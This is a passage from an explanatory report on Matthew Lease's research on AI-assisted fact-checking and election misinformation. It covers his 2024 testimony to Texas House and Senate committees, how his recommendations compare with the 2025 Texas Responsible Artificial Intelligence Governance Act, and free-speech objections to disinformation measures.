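Chatbots are a harder case, because nobody can review each answer before the user sees it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) have tested pre-bunking by chatbot and by article in an experiment that began with 5,432 voters. The team is also working with state officials on chatbots that draw on each state's election laws, according to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. Good source material will help, but a chatbot can still make the kind of error that MiniCheck detects. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined the accuracy of AI answers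 to election questions, the sources behind them and the gaps between languages. Sources matter as well as accuracy, because a voter who gets a correct answer with a poor source has no good way to know that it is correct.

### Use in newsrooms, and Meta's withdrawal

Neither of the two main papers reports that a newsroom uses one of Lease's tools in its regular work. The first presents designs, and the second presents a research prototype. The team published the prototype's code, so others could have adapted it since.

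Meta, an important customer of the intended users, announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, which paid outside organisations to check posts. This matters for Lease's work because Liu, Gwizdka and Lease had deliberately recruited participants from organisations that worked with Meta or other providers of fact-checking technology. Seven of their 16 participants were in the United States, and the other nine worked in countries that the announcement did not cover.

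Some participants had resented the partnership, saying that it turned journalists into content moderators and that they put the platforms' requests first because of the money. Without Meta, American fact-checkers have more freedom to follow their own priorities, which is what the sliders are for, but probably less money for new tools or the staff to use them. They also have fewer ways to find the claims that a ranking tool needs, now that CrowdTangle, a service many fact-checkers used to monitor social media, has closed too.

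## What Lease has told lawmakers and the public

In 2024 Lease raised his concerns about AI with two committees of the Texas Legislature, the Pentagon, and the public. Most of what he told lawmakers went well beyond fact-checking. The hearings are the best test of his influence on policy, because Texas passed a broad AI law the following year.

### The House hearing in April 2024

Dade Phelan, the speaker of the Texas House, created the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies on 2 April 2024 and gave it about six weeks to write a first report. Lease spoke first, by invitation, at its opening hearing on 29 April (committee minutes, 2024). The fullest written account of the testimony is the committee's *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024).

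Lease showed the lawmakers an AI-generated picture celebrating a Dallas Cowboys Super Bowl win that never happened. He then pointed out that most AI is much duller, such as spam filters, traffic navigation and film recommendations. People tend to stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, so the term's meaning keeps changing. He also warned that the field had twice gone through hype followed by a collapse in interest and investment. The committee added that this could happen again, though it has not so far.

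The most useful part for a lawmaker was probably a scale of how much AI does without a person. Predictions, such as a weather forecast, are at one end and leave people to decide what to do. Recommendations go further, because a shopping site that suggests products also narrows what its customers see. Decisions are at the far end, as when a spam filter hides a message or a self-driving car brakes. A legislature could use the scale to reserve its strictest rules for systems that act on their own. But the steps are less distinct in practice. Lease's 2018 experiment suggests that a prediction can sometimes have the effect of a decision.

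Much of the rest of the argument was about data. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used "if-then" rules that programmers had taken from interviews with specialists such as doctors, and they failed at complex, nuanced decisions. Modern systems find patterns in data instead, so they also pick up the data's faults. "If you train AI on low-quality data, it will yield low-quality AI," Lease told the committee. Web data reflects the prejudices of the people who wrote it and may include little from rural areas with poor internet access. The people who label examples for training add their own subjective judgements, a problem Lease knows from his research on crowdsourcing. He proposed choosing data deliberately and having more varied teams handle it.

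Lease also told the committee that as AI systems grow more complex, even their creators understand less about how they work. He suggested that legislatures could require developers to disclose their training data. This would help users judge whether a system had learned from suitable material, but it would only partly explain how the system works. For example, a bank customer could know every dataset used to train a model and still not know why she was refused a loan.

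Finally, Lease wanted governments to act before AI causes harm instead of reacting afterwards, but he did not think they should wait for perfect safety. He argued that self-driving cars will always crash sometimes, and that the better question is when they will crash less often than human drivers, because from then on they could save lives.

Lease's testimony also covered Good Systems, which the committee described as a project "aimed at ensuring AI technologies reflect societal values and minimize harm". The description is close to the programme's own idea of a good system but leaves out the partnership between people and AI.

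### The eight recommendations

The committee listed eight recommendations under Lease's name:

- require AI models to disclose the sources of their training data;
- emphasise high-quality data, to avoid bias and make AI more reliable;
- encourage human-in-the-loop systems, particularly for critical decisions;
- consider how AI may perpetuate social biases, and use diverse data and teams to reduce them;
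- weigh the effects of AI on privacy and data security;
- develop educational programmes to prepare workers for an economy driven by AI;
- outline the need for comprehensive regulatory frameworks;
- promote partnerships between universities, industry and government.

These may not be Lease's exact proposals. The committee said that software transcribed the audio of the five-and-a-half-hour hearing and a large language model then summarised the text. Staff used further queries to pull out quotations and "highlight key recommendations". People researched, edited and proofread the result, but a model may have chosen or worded some of the eight proposals.

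Most of the recommendations match the committee's longer summary of the testimony, which clearly supports those on training-data disclosure, data quality, human oversight and bias, but not the one on workforce education. Lease may have mentioned workforce education in an answer that the summary omits, or the model may have added a plausible recommendation that he never made. The recording of the hearing could show which. Some other material in the Lease chapter probably came from the committee's staff, including a table of data problems from the software company Oracle and several examples of AI in supermarkets.

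The recommendations were not an official position of Good Systems either. The select committee's *Witness List* (2024) shows Lease appearing for "Self", Lieutenant General Richard Coffman for the Army, and Justin Brookman for Consumer Reports.

According to UT Austin's *Good Systems, Great Policy* (2024), the committee's report "incorporated several of Lease's key recommendations", which set the stage for future policy discussions and possible legislation. The report does contain these recommendations, but most readers would take "incorporated" to mean that the committee had adopted them, and the committee stated that including a recommendation did not signify endorsement. It printed a list of recommendations from each of the 12 witnesses. Coffman's list overlaps with Lease's on human oversight, privacy, education and partnerships with universities.

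### The Senate hearing in August 2024

Lease testified again on 27 August, this time to the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce. He and Drew Hamilton, who directs a cybersecurity centre at Texas A&M University, briefed the senators on the state of AI and data collection. KENS 5, a San Antonio television station, quoted Lease as saying it is "very hard to put guardrails around all of the bad things" generative AI might produce. During a discussion of elections, he suggested requiring advertisers who use AI to disclose which content is real.

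The two remarks are consistent, because a legislature can regulate what campaigns do with deceptive videos even if developers can't reliably stop models from making them. But a disclosure rule works best on people who are willing to obey it. A campaign that can be identified and fined has reason to comply, while an anonymous account or a foreign government has much less reason.

Lease also gave the senators written testimony, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Witness List* (2024), so his quoted remarks are only a small part of what they received from him. The list describes him as appearing for "Self; UT Austin", a closer link to the university than in April.

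Other witnesses made similar proposals. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that campaigns for consumers, said lawmakers could require companies to audit the AI they use for important decisions and to tell people how it evaluates them, The Texas Tribune reported. She also cautioned that New York City already required audits of automated hiring tools, but few employers had carried them out. Consumer Reports lists transparency, bias and privacy among its subjects in *CR testifies before the Texas Senate Committee on artificial intelligence*, and all three are also on Lease's House list.

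The senators gave their conclusions in December, in the Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024). They recommended that organisations disclose when and how they use AI, that Texas require bias audits in critical sectors such as health care and employment, and that people affected by an AI decision have the right to a human review. These were the committee's own recommendations, unlike the lists in the House report, and three of them are close to what Lease had advocated in April. The chapter on AI doesn't name Lease, though its footnotes cite Hamilton and two other witnesses. It mentions disclosure in political advertising only as a topic that unnamed witnesses discussed.

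According to UT Austin's biography of Lease, the Texas Legislature invited him four times in 2023 and 2024 to speak about responsible AI. Two of the invitations were for the April and August hearings. The biography gives no dates or settings, and the other two may not have been for committee hearings, since legislators were also taking advice in other ways. At a public meeting in May 2024, slides by Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired the House select committee, listed an AI stakeholder group, a state advisory council and the legislature's technology caucus alongside the work of the two committees (Capriglione (2024), in *AI Stakeholder Meeting*).

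### How the recommendations compare with the 2025 law

Capriglione introduced a first AI bill in December 2024 and replaced it with House Bill 149 in March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*). The bill became law on 22 June 2025 (AGORA, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the eight recommendations with the enacted *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature).

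| Recommendation | Nearest provision in the Act |
|---|---|
| Disclose training data | No public duty; after a complaint, the attorney general may request a description of the type of data |
| Improve data quality | None |
| Keep people in the loop | No duty of human review |
| Reduce bias | Ban on AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Protect privacy and security | Some limits on biometric identification by government; data-security duties that expressly cover AI |
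| Prepare the workforce | AI training for state agencies and local governments |
| Create a regulatory framework | Bans, civil penalties and an advisory Texas Artificial Intelligence Council |
| Form partnerships | A supervised testing programme for companies, with no required role for universities |

The Act matches Lease's recommendations mostly where they are vaguest. One was for a regulatory framework, and almost any AI law would count as that. On more specific points, the Act often falls short of what Lease wanted or takes another approach.

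Bias is the clearest case. Lease had warned that even well-intentioned systems can perpetuate discrimination if nobody has chosen their data carefully. The Act bans only intentional discrimination, and under it, unequal effects on different groups are not enough by themselves to prove intent. The ban would probably not cover a hiring tool that unintentionally rejected far more women than men because of skewed data, which is the kind of system that worried Lease.

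The Act requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. It does not require disclosure of the data an AI system was trained on, and it has no rule on political advertising. The Legislature also left out the bias audits and human reviews that the Senate committee had recommended months earlier.

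The comparison is closer on acting before harm occurs. Enforcement is mostly reactive, since the attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed and must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing. But the Act protects organisations that discover their own violations through testing, which gives them a reason to look for problems early. It also protects those that find a violation in an internal review while following a recognised risk framework. The main framework it cites is guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The House committee had reproduced NIST's list of generative AI risks in its chapter on Lease's testimony.

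That link proves little, because NIST's work was already well known. Most of the other matches also prove little, because concerns about privacy, bias and human oversight were common among the witnesses. Finding them in a law doesn't show which witness, if any, was the source. Reform Austin, a Texas news site, reported that Capriglione credited the earlier version of the bill to the public, industry leaders, academics and advocacy groups.

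The best evidence that Lease influenced the bill is the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). In its statement of intent, the bill's backers credit witnesses before the House select committee and another House committee with drawing attention to AI that compromises privacy, perpetuates bias or makes mistakes. Lease had discussed all three problems. Capriglione and Senator Charles Schwertner, who carried the bill in the Senate, chaired the two committees that Lease addressed. But the statement names no witnesses, and the legislators had heard from many by then.

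An early draft with Lease's wording, or a legislator who traced a provision to him, would be stronger evidence of his influence. The evidence for two of his colleagues, Greenberg and Fleischmann, is closer to that. Spencer Schumacher, director of the technology caucus, asked them for advice on AI regulation and told UT Austin that "Good Systems has been useful for us". It is fair to conclude that Lease helped to educate lawmakers at an early stage, but not that he shaped any particular provision.

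The Act may have weakened another contribution by Good Systems. Strover and Greenberg had advised an Austin city council member on a resolution, passed unanimously in February 2024, that called for ethical guidelines and regular audits of the city's own AI. The Act overrides local rules on the use of AI systems, and Austin could lose some of those protections if courts apply that clause to a city's rules for its own departments.

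### The Pentagon visit

In March 2024, a month before the House hearing, Lease went to the Pentagon with Sentis and Stone. They were among eight academics who met Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under a pilot scheme to connect the military's senior staff with university researchers. A UT Austin office for defence research organised the meeting.

Lease told UT Austin that the university and the military shared an interest in the "information environment" and what it means for national security. He also said that the discussions were "helpful in shaping our research". The university presented the visit as an example of its researchers influencing national security, but that remark describes the discussions influencing the research. Military analysts are also a possible audience for the core project's work, since they, like reporters, may want to know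 whether a claim is true, though they will use the answer very differently.

### Elections and free speech

Lease discussed disclosure again in an interview with Good Systems just before the November 2024 election. In 2023, the Republican Party had released an AI-generated advertisement that depicted a bleak future under President Joe Biden. It carried a small disclaimer, but Lease said that no law required one. A 2019 Texas law made it a crime to fabricate a deceptive video to influence an election, but it did not require such videos to be labelled.

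Lease was more worried that a claim could go viral on election day before anyone had time to verify it, though he said fact-checkers are fairly good at responding to false information afterwards. His own approach is hard to apply in this situation because careful human review takes time that voters may not have. Forecasting falsehoods, which the fact-checkers in his co-design study had suggested, would do little against a new story about a particular polling station.

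Lease also said that people have an individual responsibility to get their information from respected providers and should pause before they share something. His colleague Lukito agreed that public awareness matters but also wanted companies and governments to do more. Lease's proposals to the Legislature show that he didn't think individual caution was enough either.

Any attempt to reduce disinformation raises the question of who decides what is false. On a podcast about misinformation and AI from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jennifer Huddleston and David Inserra ask who should have that power online. They suggest that humility, media literacy and a competitive internet might work better than censorship. Their objection is general, not aimed at Lease, but AI makes it more pressing. If a large platform uses one AI model to hide false posts, wrongly judging a claim false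 could silence thousands of people at once, whereas rivals can correct a newspaper that makes the same mistake.

Lease discussed disinformation for 51 minutes with the podcaster Stephen Walther in October 2024. Walther (2024), in *OpenAI Changes Everything*, introduced the episode by asking how to combat disinformation without infringing free speech. The published description does not include Lease's answer.

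The design of Lease's fact-checking tools provides part of an answer, because a fact-check usually produces an article that readers can accept or reject, which adds to public debate without removing anything from it. Lease's emphasis on individual judgement is also close to Cato's preference for media literacy.

His disclosure proposal is harder to defend on those grounds because it would compel advertisers to say something. The Texas Tribune reported that Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, warned at the Senate hearing that new AI laws must not violate the First Amendment. A rule limited to realistic fabricated scenes would probably be easier to justify than one covering every use of AI, which might force a campaign to label an advertisement because software had corrected the lighting.

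The objection is strongest against content moderation, which UT Austin describes as a continuing focus of Lease's lab. Moderators can remove posts or make them harder to find, so their mistakes restrict speech. Involving a person may catch some of a machine's errors, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to decide, since a human moderator can suppress a legitimate opinion too.
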